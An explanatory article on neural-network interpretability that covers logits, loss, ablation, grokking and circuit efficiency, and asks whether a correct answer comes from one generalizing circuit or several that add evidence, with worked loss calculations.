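# Does a neural network's correct answer come from one generalizing circuit or several? What loss and ablation measurements can show

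## Logits, loss, circuits and ablation

A neural network that classifies inputs can reach a correct answer in more than one way. For example, a network that identifies dog breeds from photographs may recognize a Labrador by the shape of its snout or by its ear. If the photograph was in the training data, the network may instead have stored its label. These computations all produce the output "Labrador", but their results will differ when the photograph is new, when a hand covers the ear, or when a researcher disables part of the network to see what changes.

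Google Research's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes an image network in which detecting a floppy ear raises the probability of "Labrador retriever". Most photographs of dogs also show the snout, and *Decomposing independent generalizations in neural networks*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, points out that with good enough detectors, either feature alone would identify the breed. A correct answer could therefore come from one detector or from several working together. To find out which, researchers mainly measure the network's loss and how that loss changes when they remove part of the network.

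### From scores to loss

A classifier's last step is to give each possible answer a number called a logit, which is higher for answers the network favours more. Logits can be any size, positive or negative. To turn them into probabilities, the network raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, an operation called the softmax. In an example from *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, logits of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog become probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, because a constant added to all three cancels in the division. The chicken's logit is 1.2 higher than the cat's, which makes chicken e^1.2, or about 3.3, times as probable.

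The odds on an answer are its probability divided by one minus that probability, so a probability of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which is zero for an even chance and about 4.6 for odds of 99 to 1. Logarithms turn the multiplication of odds into addition, so log-odds are convenient for combining evidence.

The margin is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. With two classes, the margin equals the log-odds of the right answer. With more classes, there is a margin for each wrong answer, and Dive into Deep Learning uses only the smallest, the one for the wrong answer with the highest logit, because its sign determines whether the network is right. The log-odds are then a little lower than that margin, because the other wrong answers also have some probability. With ten classes, the difference is at most ln 9, about 2.2,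 which occurs when all nine wrong answers have the same logit.

Training usually tries to lower the cross-entropy loss: minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, averaged over inputs. In the animal example the loss is 0.37 if the picture really shows a chicken and 2.30 if it shows a dog. For two classes the probability of the right answer is 1/(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin, and so

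loss = ln(1 + e^(−m)).

When the margin m is large, e^(−m) is tiny, and the logarithm of one plus a tiny number is almost exactly that number, so the loss is close to e^(−m). In this exponential tail, every further 4.6 units of margin divide the loss by about a hundred. The table's values are calculated from the formula, not measured on a network, and assume that all inputs have the same margin.

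| Margin m | Odds on the right answer | Probability of the right answer | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.5 | about 0.69 | a tie (50% if chance breaks it) |
| 4.6 | about 100 to 1 | 0.99 | about 0.01 | 100% |
| 9.2 | about 10,000 to 1 | 0.9999 | about 0.0001 | 100% |
| 13.8 | about 1,000,000 to 1 | 0.999999 | about 0.000001 | 100% |

As the margin rises from 4.6, accuracy stays at 100% while the loss falls by a factor of ten thousand. Accuracy therefore can't distinguish these three networks. If they differ in how many circuits contribute to each answer, only the loss can show it.

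A tiny loss can come from more evidence or from larger weights applied to the same evidence. Dive into Deep Learning points out that once a simple linear classifier gets every training example right, multiplying all its weights by a factor above one multiplies every margin by that factor and drives the loss towards zero without changing any decision. For example, doubling a margin from 4.6 to 9.2 makes the loss a hundred times smaller.

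Averaging also causes trouble, because an average loss can depend more on a few hard cases than on how the network handles the rest. Suppose 9,999 inputs have a margin of 13.8 and one input is a tie. The average loss works out to about 0.00007, seventy times the loss on a typical input, and nearly all of it comes from the tie.

### Circuits, memorization and generalization

Researchers use "circuit" in more than one sense. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) uses it for an internal mechanism by which a network works, and covers only mechanisms that run from the input to the logits, so that each could serve as a classifier by itself. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) uses the definition common in work on language models: a sparse subgraph of the model's components that is causally responsible for a behaviour. The components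 may be attention heads (units that carry information from one word position to another), whole blocks of neurons, or single neurons.

To answer the question about the dog, we need a definition of "circuit" close to the one Varma and colleagues use. Here, a circuit is a part of a network's computation that by itself pushes the output towards some answer. The ear detector and its path to the "Labrador" logit form a circuit. A neuron that detects a slanted edge near the ear is not a circuit, because it doesn't favour any breed by itself.

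Counting the components behind a prediction does not show how many circuits produced it. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) writes the part of a language model's logit that comes from its components as an exact sum, with one term per component, and asks how many terms matter. The answer depends heavily on how the terms are counted. Across eighteen models, adding up absolute sizes puts between three thousand and two hundred thousand components behind one prediction. But many terms have opposite signs and cancel, and measured against the net total, the same prediction rests on dozens. In the model Oskin studied most closely, built to the design of GPT-2 small (a 2019 language model that is still a standard test model), eight components were enough to produce the same next word with every other component at that position set to zero. Those eight could be separate sources of evidence or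 links in one chain, and the sum at the output would look the same in either case.

The size of the units in a circuit also affects the results. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks from five language models, at two levels of detail. At the level of heads and blocks, using one of their two search methods, they found that a median of 88.6% of the circuit for a single example belonged to a common core for its task. But that core was hardly specific to the task, since removing another task's circuit reduced accuracy nearly as much, with a gap of only 0.7 percentage points. At the level of single neurons, removing a task's own neurons hurt that task far more than removing another task's, but a median of just 3.9% of each example's circuit belonged to the common core. Networks may therefore not divide neatly into separate circuits. In *The generalization phase diagram*, Dmitry Vaintrob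 warns that this division breaks down even in very simple cases, though he still uses it as an approximation.

Researchers use training data to adjust a network's weights and keep held-out data back for testing. A memorizing circuit helps only on one or a few particular training examples, while a generalizing circuit also helps on unseen inputs. In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) showed this difference in the weights of a small network. They trained it to report whether the first three digits in a string of thirty ones and zeros included an odd number of ones. The other 27 digits were noise. While the network was memorizing its 1,200 training strings, it had large weights on the noise digits, which help to tell one string from another. Once it generalized, those weights had shrunk almost to zero.

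That network also showed grokking, in which a network begins to generalize long after it has fitted its training data. Researchers found grokking in 2021 in tiny models trained on toy tasks, where accuracy on held-out data rose suddenly after a long stretch near chance.

The line between memorizing and generalizing circuits is less sharp outside toy tasks. Vaintrob gives the example of French verbs, where the rule for regular verbs is general but irregular conjugations have to be memorized. Irregular verbs appear about as often in held-out text as in training text, so a network that has memorized their forms will do well on both and count as having generalized by the held-out test. Vaintrob therefore ranks circuits by how much they help relative to their complexity, on a scale with pure memorization at one end. *Efficiency spectra and bucket of circuits cartoons*, a follow-up post, describes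 the two ends simply, with a memorizing circuit that improves the answer for one data point and a generalizing circuit that improves it for all inputs.

Held-out data settle part of the question about the dog. A network that has only stored its training photographs will fail on new ones, but a network with an ear circuit, a snout circuit or both will pass. To tell these three apart, someone has to ablate, or remove, part of the network.

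### Ablation

Ablation is the removal or neutralizing of a part of a network to see what changes. The usual measure is a difference:

effect of the ablation = loss with the part ablated − loss of the intact network.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) compares the ablated network's outputs with the intact network's. Other researchers compare the ablated outputs with the correct labels, which is more natural when the question is why an answer was right.

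"Removal" is a loose word for what happens. The later layers expect a number from the ablated part, so the researcher has to put some number there. Li and Janson set out the common choices:

- Zero ablation writes a zero.
- Mean ablation writes the part's average value over many inputs.
- Resample ablation writes the value that the part takes on another input, drawn at random.
- Counterfactual ablation writes the value from a matched input, which is like the original except in the feature under study.

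None of these replacements is quite the same as having no ear detector. Li and Janson separate two effects of ablation. Deletion removes the information about this input, while "spoofing" inserts a value that carries information of its own, which the later layers process as if it were real. In the dog classifier, resampling might put a beagle's ear next to a Labrador's snout. If the answer then changes to "beagle", the Labrador's ear may have been the main support for "Labrador", or the beagle's ear may have outweighed a snout that would have been enough on its own. With zero ablation, the ear detector may never have output a zero during training, so training may not have determined how the later layers respond to one.

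To reduce the spoofing, Li and Janson search for the constant replacement that does the least damage on average. No other input-independent replacement can have a smaller effect, so any extra effect from one must be spoofing. They tried this on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". For the median component, the effect under their method was 11.1% of that under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. By these figures, most of the damage that the standard methods measure in this task has little to do with the information the component carried.

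Later work on newer models is mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that under resample ablation, circuits did slightly better on the band of inputs used to extract them, which suggests they might be specialized. In the Pythia family of language models, this advantage vanished under zero ablation, and in two of the models it reversed. Under mean ablation, it was no longer statistically significant in any model. Li and Subramani, by contrast, repeated their zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation and reached the same conclusions. Because removing any large set of components does some harm, they also compared each circuit with a random set of the same size and mix of component types, and attributed only the difference to the circuit. An ablation result that depends on one replacement value, or lacks a random-set control, is weak evidence about how many circuits a network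 uses.

### One circuit or several

When a trained network classifies an input correctly, its margin on that input is positive. The question is whether one circuit produces that margin or several circuits each contribute part of it, with each also helping on unseen inputs. There are three views, and a network may fit one of them on some inputs and another on the rest.

On the single-circuit view, one circuit, either memorizing or generalizing, produces each correct answer. On the parallel-evidence view, a correct answer is the sum of contributions from several generalizing circuits, as when a circuit that detects ears and another that detects snouts both raise the logit for "Labrador". On the shared-computation view, memorizing and generalizing use the same machinery and don't divide into separate, countable circuits, as the other two views assume they do.

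## The view that each correct answer comes from a single circuit

The single-circuit view suits a network that has learned one rule and a set of exceptions. French verbs are an example, because each verb needs either the rule or a memorized exception, but not both. Vaintrob described this view in a comment under his 2025 LessWrong post *Logits, log-odds, and loss for parallel circuits*. On this view, removing a circuit makes the network fail only on the inputs that circuit handles. He thinks much machine-learning work considers only this view, which is the natural one when a network has one generalizing circuit and all its other circuits memorize.

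The best evidence for the view comes from research on grokking, but "single circuit" is Vaintrob's description, not a claim the grokking researchers make. Rohin Shah, who co-wrote Varma and colleagues' paper, told the company Arize AI that their core assumption was that one network can learn, in parallel, several circuits, or ways of reaching low loss.

### Why a network would give up memorized answers

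Grokking is puzzling because gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight slightly in whichever direction lowers the loss, and the loss is already low before the network generalizes. Varma and colleagues explain the later change by weight decay, a common penalty on large weights:

total loss = cross-entropy loss + (α/2) × (parameter norm)²

The parameter norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Larger logits lower the cross-entropy, but producing them takes larger weights, which raise the penalty. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits from a small parameter norm. If the generalizing circuit is more efficient, the network can lower its total loss by strengthening that circuit and weakening the memorizing one. The change comes late because the network learns the memorizing circuit faster.

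To check that these ingredients were enough, Varma and colleagues built a simulation from two fixed lookup tables. The generalizing table gives the right answer on all inputs, while the memorizing table is right on training inputs and confidently wrong on test inputs. Gradient descent controls only the strength of each table. The model grokked when the generalizing table needed a smaller parameter norm to produce the same logits but was slower to strengthen. That table started to grow noticeably by about step 2,500 and then took over from the memorizing one. When the generalizing table instead needed the larger norm, test loss never fell. When both tables learned at the same speed, test loss fell together with training loss.

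The two tables add their logits, so both contribute to the correct answer on a training input. A correct answer comes from the generalizing table alone only on a test input, where the memorizing table's logits count against it. The simulation therefore fits the single-circuit view on test inputs but not, in general, on training inputs.

How much each circuit contributes depends on the penalty for strengthening it. Varma and colleagues assume that a circuit's logits grow as its parameter norm raised to the power κ, where κ is the number of layers in a simple network. The penalty for a circuit of strength w is then proportional to w^(2/κ). Suppose that two equally efficient circuits must together supply a logit of 10. With κ = 1, the penalty is 10² = 100 if one circuit supplies it all and 5² + 5² = 50 if they share it equally, so sharing gives the lower penalty. With κ = 4, the penalty is √10,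 or about 3.2, for one circuit and 2√5, or about 4.5, for two, so using one circuit gives the lower penalty.

Varma and colleagues prove a general version for any number of circuits that give the same logits on the training data. When κ is below 2, every circuit keeps some strength, and the more efficient ones get more. When κ is 2 or higher, any circuit less efficient than the best keeps none. Their simulation set κ to 1.2 and gave the memorizing table twice the norm of the generalizing one. With these values, their formula gives a ratio of 8 to 1, so at the optimum the memorizing table would still supply a ninth of the right answer's logit on every training input. They present the simulation as a check on the ingredients, not a forecast for real networks, so the exact ratio means little. But the single-circuit view requires the case where only the most efficient circuit survives, and the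 theory also allows several circuits to contribute, including several generalizing ones.

### The critical dataset size

The theory also has to explain why the generalizing circuit should be more efficient. Suppose that a network has fitted its training data and someone adds one more example. The network needs a larger parameter norm only if it gets that example wrong. A general rule already gets new examples right, while a memorizing circuit needs more norm for nearly every one. With a handful of examples, memorizing probably takes less norm than the general rule. As the data grow, the two norms become equal at what Varma and colleagues call the critical dataset size. This size depends only on how the two norms compare, so the strength of the weight decay shouldn't change it.

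The researchers tested this on addition modulo 113, in which the network adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. There are 12,769 such questions. The networks were small, single-layer transformers, the design that language models use. The researchers trained some networks on random answers so that they could only memorize. They trained others on large datasets to get networks that only generalized, and checked that over 95% of the size of the logits came from the trigonometric method that networks are known to learn for this task.

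As the dataset grew, the memorizing networks needed a larger norm to reach a given logit, while the generalizing networks needed the same norm at every size. Shah, speaking for Varma and colleagues, said the two norms were equal at roughly 500 to 1,000 examples. At those sizes, the memorizing networks' norms reached 27 to 33, the usual range for the generalizing networks.

One weakness is the use of memorized random answers as a proxy for what the memorizing part of an ordinary network stores. True sums have a regularity that random answers lack, since a + b equals b + a, so a network may be able to store them more efficiently.

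### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

If the theory is right, a network that has grokked should go back to memorizing when most of its training data is removed. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They trained networks on all 12,769 questions until they generalized perfectly, then kept training them on a small subset. One set of runs used seven subset sizes from 390 to 1,494 questions, with ten random seeds (different random starting conditions) for each. On small enough subsets, test accuracy collapsed while training accuracy stayed at 100%. The collapse was sharp as the subset shrank, and it happened at almost the same subset size for different strengths of weight decay. The researchers also tried nine other tasks, and many of those networks ungrokked too. For most of the tasks, the subset size at which this happened again didn't depend on the weight decay.

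Networks often forget an old task when they train on a new one, but that can't explain ungrokking, because these networks saw no new data. Ungrokking is therefore good evidence that memorizing and generalizing compete, but not that the general rule is a single circuit. Several generalizing circuits could each handle new examples without a larger weight norm, so their combined norm would also cross the norm needed for memorizing as the training set shrank. Test accuracy also can't show whether part of a rule dropped out early if the remaining parts still gave the right answers.

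Near the critical dataset size, memorizing and generalizing should be about equally efficient. The theory left open whether a network would then use one or a mix of both. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks, ten for each of twenty dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050. At least six clearly showed semi-grokking, or late and partial generalization, and one of these ended with a test accuracy of 83%. Six in 200 is a low rate, but efficiency varies considerably with the random seed, so the researchers had to rely on chance to get two circuits of nearly equal efficiency. The paper also reported odd spikes in test accuracy during semi-grokking, which Shah, on behalf of the group, later said were probably caused by a bug in the plotting code.

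These mixtures count against the view that each correct answer comes from a single circuit. In the ungrokking runs, the ratio of the generalizing circuit's contribution to the memorizing circuit's contribution to the correct answer's logit rose smoothly over six orders of magnitude as dataset size increased. In the middle of that range, both circuits contribute to the same training answers.

The threshold is less definite than the theory implies. One network trained from scratch reached about 70% test accuracy with around 2,000 questions, while networks that had already grokked kept that accuracy with 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues accept that a single critical size is an oversimplification, because the random starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

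### Does gradient descent prefer general circuits?

Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because grokking also occurs without it, though it is slower and often much harder to produce. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar effect.

An earlier debate on LessWrong was about what that effect might be. One side argued that each training example pushes the network towards circuits that answer it correctly. A circuit that answers many examples is therefore reinforced often, while a circuit that stores one example is reinforced only by that example and decays while the network trains on the others. On this account, small circuits gradually merge into more general ones. Shah argued instead that tasks like modular addition have no useful intermediate between memorizing and the true rule. He suggested that memorizing is so complicated that a network doing it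 might reach a probability of only, say, 0.95 for the right answer, while the simpler rule could reach 0.99. His opponent replied that storing answers is easy for a network. Shah then objected that if the memorizing circuit already gave every right answer a probability near one, there would be no gradient left to learn from, yet the network keeps changing.

Near-certainty in memorized answers would slow the learning of a general rule without stopping it. With two classes, a small increase in the margin lowers the loss at a rate of 1 − p, where p is the probability of the right answer. The rate is 0.05 at a probability of 0.95 and 0.0001 at a probability of 0.9999, which is five hundred times smaller, but it never reaches zero. Weight decay also keeps the network from getting that certain, since at some point more confidence increases the weight penalty more than it lowers the loss.

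The objection also depends on the memorizing circuit and the general rule both adding to the margin on the same example. If only one circuit handled each input, a well-memorized answer would not remove the gradient for the rule.

The two sides later moved somewhat closer. Shah accepted that the general circuit grows smoothly and that he had been wrong to picture a random search for it. He still thinks semi-grokking would be hard to explain by merging. But even during the debate, he expected most networks to learn by merging, with grokking confined to unusual tasks where a halfway rule is useless. The paper's theory has the same restriction, as Varma and colleagues say it relies on there being no circuits between the memorizing and generalizing groups.

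### A small subnetwork takes over

If one rule replaces memorization, researchers should be able to find it in the weights. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, looked for such a rule in networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, trained on a parity task. Each input was a string of forty values, each +1 or −1, and the answer was the product of three of them. The network had to learn which three positions mattered from 1,000 examples. At different points in training, the researchers removed the neurons with the smallest incoming weights, stopping just before the predictions changed.

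The number of neurons the networks needed fell by orders of magnitude as they began to generalize. In five runs, the final subnetworks had 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons. Until shortly before generalization began, these neurons had about the same average norm as the rest. Then their norms grew rapidly while those of the other neurons shrank. Afterwards, the subnetwork alone could reproduce the full network's predictions, and the remaining neurons' predictions matched the full network's less well than before.

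This is the clearest case for a single generalizing circuit, since the remaining neurons show no sign of holding a second copy of the rule. But the set-up favours that result. The researchers trained with hinge loss, which penalizes an answer only until its margin reaches 1. Once the first circuit had brought every answer to that margin, a second generalizing circuit could not lower the loss further, whereas under cross-entropy it still could. The networks also had two layers of weights, which corresponds to κ = 2 in the analysis by Varma and colleagues. If that analysis carries over, training should leave only the most efficient circuit.

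Even in this case, the number of circuits depends on what we count as one. Merrill and colleagues suspect that the eight-neuron subnetworks use one neuron for each of the eight possible combinations of the three values, and that the six-neuron ones use a compressed version. In the eight-neuron design, only one neuron responds to any given input and pushes the output towards the right answer. Each correct answer would then come from a single neuron, as the single-circuit view requires, but the general rule would be divided among eight neurons that each handle a different combination.

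The earlier, dense phase also involves more than memorization. In another experiment, Merrill and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on modular arithmetic. On addition, test accuracy before grokking was already about as high as a network could get by memorizing a + b and giving the same answer for b + a. On division, where the order matters, it was near zero. A network can therefore generalize a little from memorized cases before it learns the full rule. The efficiency theory leaves out this kind of intermediate circuit. A speaker in *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, a dialogue on LessWrong, finds the sparse-subnetwork account useful but suspects that it misses many interesting cases.

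### Model size and the competition for weights

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, found that larger networks needed less data to generalize on modular addition, even though they have more room to memorize. They varied the hidden size of a one-layer transformer, which is the number of values it uses to represent each symbol. Networks with a hidden size of 64 reached near-perfect accuracy on held-out questions after training on 3,000 examples, while those with a hidden size of 32 needed about 4,000. Separate tests with random answers confirmed that larger networks can memorize more. These tests gave a + b and b + a the same random answer, so the networks could use the fact that order doesn't matter, as it doesn't in true sums.

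Huang and colleagues combined the two trends into a map of what happens during training:

| Hidden size | Training examples | What the network did |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3,000 | memorized part of the data, then began to generalize, with training and held-out accuracy rising together |
| 32 | 2,600 | memorized everything and did not generalize |
| 32 | 3,000 | memorized everything, then generalized in part |
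| 64 | 3,000 | memorized everything, then generalized almost perfectly |

The smallest network comes closest to combining a rule with memorized cases. It can't store all the data, so it needs the rule to get its training answers right. Its parameter norm rises as it generalizes, whereas in grokking the norm falls. A network can therefore learn a rule for reasons other than efficiency. This result did not appear with every random seed.

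The map also accounts for double descent, in which performance on new data improves as models grow, then worsens, then improves again. With 2,600 training examples, held-out accuracy rose with hidden size, dropped to zero for hidden sizes between 24 and 40, and then recovered. With 4,000 or 5,000 examples, there was no drop. The researchers predicted that a harder rule would make the drop more pronounced. They tested this by squaring the sum before taking the remainder, and with 3,000 examples the drop got deeper.

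Huang and colleagues also mixed 3,000 addition questions with 3,000 to 6,000 subtraction questions that had random answers. The networks then had to be about 1,570 times larger before they generalized well on addition. Some of these questions clearly belong to one circuit, because a network can only learn the random subtraction answers by memorizing them and can only solve new addition questions by using the rule. The addition questions in the training set are less clear, since a network could answer them using memory, the rule, or both.

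Huang and colleagues used only held-out accuracy to tell the circuits apart. Held-out accuracy would be high with any number of generalizing circuits, so their map holds whether the network implements the rule with one circuit or several.

### Whether the general rule is one unit

Varma and colleagues analysed the network's output, but their method also treats the generalizing solution as a single circuit. They compared the logits with 56 wave-like patterns that the trigonometric method can produce, counting whatever matched any of them as generalizing and the rest as memorizing. This divides the output into two parts however many circuits there are. The division is imprecise because both circuits favour the same answers on training data, which puts some of the memorizing circuit's contribution in the generalizing total. That total combines the few separate frequencies that each network relies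 on.

Varma and colleagues use the same symbol for a single generalizing circuit and for a whole family of them. Some of their runs suggest that a network can learn more than one. A network trained on 1,532 questions reached a test accuracy of about 55% and stayed there for ten million passes through the data. Then its parameter norm dropped suddenly and its accuracy rose to 100%. They speculate that the network had learned a more efficient generalizing circuit, and that the stages of such a run may be mixtures of several circuits. They had picked this run for a closer look, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

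Measuring the complexity of the whole network has the same limitation. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues estimate complexity from how far they can compress a network. The estimate rises as the network memorizes and falls when it generalizes. Networks trained without regularization (penalties such as weight decay) never generalize, and their estimated complexity stays high. This fits the idea that a simple solution replaces a complicated one, but a simple solution can still have several parts, and one complexity estimate for the whole network can't separate them.

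Outside toy tasks, Varma and colleagues expect a language model to need many families of circuits rather than a single rule. These would handle spelling, grammar, arithmetic and so on, and would vary widely in efficiency and learning speed. Spelling and grammar can both affect which word comes next, so a correct prediction could easily have more than one source.

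## The view that several circuits add evidence for the same answer

A network that uses both spelling and grammar should predict the next word with higher confidence than a network that uses only one. The parallel-evidence view holds that correct answers in general combine evidence in this way. In the comment that also describes the single-circuit view, Vaintrob contrasts "a single coherent generalizing circuit behavior" with "multiple parallel generalizing 'subprocesses' giving independent predictions". He says both occur at once, but the second is in some sense "the info-theoretic default".

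He calls it the default because the best way to combine independent pieces of evidence is to add their log-odds, and most of what a neural network does is addition.

### Why odds multiply

Vaintrob explains the idea with two forecasters, Alice and Bob, who each give odds on an event. Both are calibrated, meaning that events they call 80% likely happen 80% of the time. If Bob has the same information as Alice, his forecast adds nothing to hers. But if their errors are independent, the best way to combine their forecasts is to multiply the odds. Two forecasts of 2 to 1 then combine to give 4 to 1, and ten give 1,024 to 1.

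"Independent" here means independent given the outcome. Two forecasters who are each right 99% of the time will agree on about 98% of events, so their forecasts are strongly correlated. But their errors have to be unrelated, meaning that Bob is no more or less likely to get an event wrong when Alice does.

The rule follows from Bayes' theorem. Write O(H) for the odds on a hypothesis H before any evidence (the prior odds) and O(H | A) for the odds given evidence A. Then

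O(H | A) = O(H) × P(A | H) / P(A | not H).

The fraction compares the probability of the evidence if H is true with its probability if H is false. Statisticians call it the Bayes factor. If a second piece of evidence, B, is independent of A both when H is true and when H is false, its Bayes factor simply multiplies the result:

O(H | A, B) = O(H) × [P(A | H) / P(A | not H)] × [P(B | H) / P(B | not H)].

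Alice's odds already equal the prior odds times her Bayes factor, and Bob's equal the prior odds times his. Multiplying their forecasts therefore counts the prior twice, and one copy has to come out:

combined odds = Alice's odds × Bob's odds / prior odds

combined log-odds = Alice's log-odds + Bob's log-odds − prior log-odds.

With n forecasters, the last term becomes n − 1 times the prior log-odds. Vaintrob's version omits this term, which is correct when the prior odds are even, because their logarithm is zero. Otherwise the term can matter a lot. For example, if one photograph in ten shows a Labrador, the prior odds are 1 to 9. If the ear and the snout would each raise those odds to 2 to 1 on their own, each multiplies the odds by 18, and together they raise them to 36 to 1. Multiplying the two 2-to-1 odds without the correction gives only 4 to 1. A network can make this correction with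 a bias, a constant it adds to a logit for every input.

This way of counting evidence is older than neural networks. Alan Turing used Bayes factors to help break the German navy's Enigma cipher during the Second World War. In *Weight of Evidence*, the statistician I. J. Good, who worked with Turing, calls the logarithm of the Bayes factor the weight of evidence. Adding it to the initial log-odds gives the final log-odds. Turing named the unit the ban. One ban multiplies the odds by ten, so a circuit that moves the odds from even to 100 to 1 supplies two bans.

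When there are more than two possible answers, the same sum applies to any pair. An ear circuit and a snout circuit would each contribute to the margin of "Labrador" over "beagle", and separately to its margin over "poodle".

### From forecasters to circuits

A photograph of a Labrador has only one correct label, but Vaintrob argues that the label depends on more features than a network can learn. The label is therefore still uncertain given only the features the network has learned, and the best output is the log-odds of the label given those features. A network might compute one estimate from the ear and another from the snout, in parallel, and add the two at the output.

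He thinks the designers of early neural networks chose logits because they knew this statistical argument. Baum and Wilczek's early paper, *Supervised Learning of Probability Distributions by Neural Networks*, partly supports him. They proposed treating the values of a network's input and output neurons as probabilities and training the network to raise the log likelihood of the data. That gives a statistical reason for the loss function, but it would apply equally to a network with one circuit.

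Some networks are designed with this parallel structure. In *Products of Experts*, Hinton (1999) proposed combining several simple models, or experts, by multiplying their probabilities and rescaling the result to add up to one. He contrasted this with a mixture, which averages the probabilities. If two forecasters both say 99%, the average is 99%, however independent they are. Multiplying, starting from even odds, gives 99.99%. Each expert can therefore be vague. For handwritten digits, Hinton suggested that one expert could check the overall shape while others checked small pieces of the strokes. In language, one could check that the tenses agree and another that the subject and verb agree in number.

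Hinton also tested the idea on real digits by training one product of 100 experts on images of the digit 2 and another on images of the digit 3. He then used their scores to label 200 new images, with two errors. Each expert was a network with a single hidden unit. His later paper, *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence* (2002), explains that when such a unit is on, its weights specify the log-odds that each pixel is on. These experts show that a network can work well by adding many weak pieces of evidence, but they model images rather than labels, so they are only an analogy for circuits in an ordinary classifier.

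Vaintrob gives three examples where he believes ordinary training produces such circuits: nose and ear detectors in image networks, a digit classifier that he studied with Nina Panickssery, and modular addition, where a network uses several frequencies at once. He warns that the idea is "not a theorem or even a 'soft law' of any sort", and that it breaks down once the network or its features become at all complicated. He compares it to the ideal gas, a model that leaves out most of what real gases do but still explains a good deal of their behaviour.

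The theory of circuit efficiency doesn't rule out these circuits, even in deeper networks. Varma and colleagues' result that only the most efficient circuit survives applies to circuits with the same logits on the training data. A second circuit with the same logits can help only by producing them more efficiently. But a circuit with independent errors is usually right on the inputs that the first gets wrong, so it can lower the loss on those inputs, where strengthening the first circuit would raise it.

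### How small the loss should be

Vaintrob uses the odds rule to estimate how the loss depends on the number of circuits. If each circuit gives odds of about 100 to 1 on the right answer, which he equates with about 99% accuracy, two circuits give odds of 10,000 to 1 and three give 1,000,000 to 1. For a confident correct answer, the loss is roughly one divided by the odds, so he puts it at around 1/10,000 for two circuits and 1/1,000,000 for three, ignoring corrections he expects to be small. If this is right, each extra circuit makes the loss a hundred times smaller, and researchers might be able to count circuits from the loss alone.

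The estimate is correct for an input on which all the circuits favour the right answer. But a circuit that is right on 99% of inputs is wrong on the other 1%, where its log-odds count against the right answer. The table shows the average loss, calculated rather than measured on a network, for two equally common classes and circuits with independent errors. Each circuit is right on 99% of inputs and gives odds of 99 to 1, or log-odds of about 4.6, to the answer it favours.

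| Circuits | Case | Share of inputs | Loss on each input | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 99% | 0.010 | 0.0099 |
| 1 | wrong | 1% | 4.6 | 0.0461 |
| | **average loss, one circuit** | | | **0.056** |
| 2 | both right | 98.01% | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | one right, one wrong | 1.98% | 0.69 | 0.0137 |
| 2 | both wrong | 0.01% | 9.2 | 0.0009 |
| | **average loss, two circuits** | | | **0.015** |
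| 3 | all right | 97.03% | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| 3 | two right, one wrong | 2.94% | 0.010 | 0.0003 |
| 3 | one right, two wrong | 0.03% | 4.6 | 0.0014 |
| 3 | all wrong | 0.0001% | 13.8 | 0.00001 |
| | **average loss, three circuits** | | | **0.0017** |

Vaintrob's figures appear in the rows where every circuit is right, which cover at least 97% of inputs but contribute almost nothing to the average loss. With two circuits, most of the loss comes from ties, where one circuit gives evidence for "Labrador", the other gives evidence for "beagle", and their log-odds cancel. With three, most of it comes from the 3 inputs in 10,000 where two wrong circuits outweigh the correct one. The average loss is about 150 times Vaintrob's estimate for two circuits and about 1,700 times his estimate for three.

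Adding a second circuit cuts the loss to about a quarter but leaves accuracy at 99% if ties are broken at random. Adding a third raises accuracy to 99.97%.

On the inputs where all the circuits agree, each new circuit divides the loss by about 99. The average loss falls much more slowly, and the ties show why. Take an even number of circuits, n, and suppose that half are right and half are wrong. Any particular split of this kind has a probability of (0.01 × 0.99)^(n/2). There are fewer than 2^n ways to choose which circuits are wrong, so the share of inputs that end in a tie is less than

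2^n × (0.01 × 0.99)^(n/2) = (2√(0.01 × 0.99))^n ≈ 0.2^n.

The Chernoff bound, a standard result in statistics, gives the same rate for the errors of the combined prediction. In the long run, each new circuit divides them by about five. The average loss also follows that rate, though unevenly, because an odd number of circuits can't tie. Continuing the calculation shows that it takes five circuits, not two, to bring the average loss below 1/10,000, and eight, not three, to bring it below 1/1,000,000.

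The second circuit helps less than the odds suggest because the first leaves little uncertainty to remove. With two equally common classes and no evidence, the loss is 0.69. One circuit lowers it to 0.056, which removes 92% of the uncertainty about the label, so a second can remove at most the remaining 8%. When two good independent forecasters predict the same event, their log-odds add but their information doesn't, because each already knows most of what there is to know about it. Vaintrob's description of independent forecasters as having knowledge that doesn't overlap therefore can't be literally true of them.

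The calculation also assumes that a circuit is equally confident on every input, but in practice its confidence would vary. *The Accumulation of Imprecise Weights of Evidence* (Good, 2003) reports Turing's result that if the weight of evidence is normally distributed and measured in natural logarithms, its variance is twice its average. If a circuit supplies an average weight of 4.6 in favour of the correct answer, the standard deviation is about 3.0, and the evidence counts against that answer on about 6% of inputs. Three such circuits supply an average of 13.8, or odds of about a million to one, but their total still counts against the correct answer on about 0.4% of inputs.

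### When the original estimate could still hold

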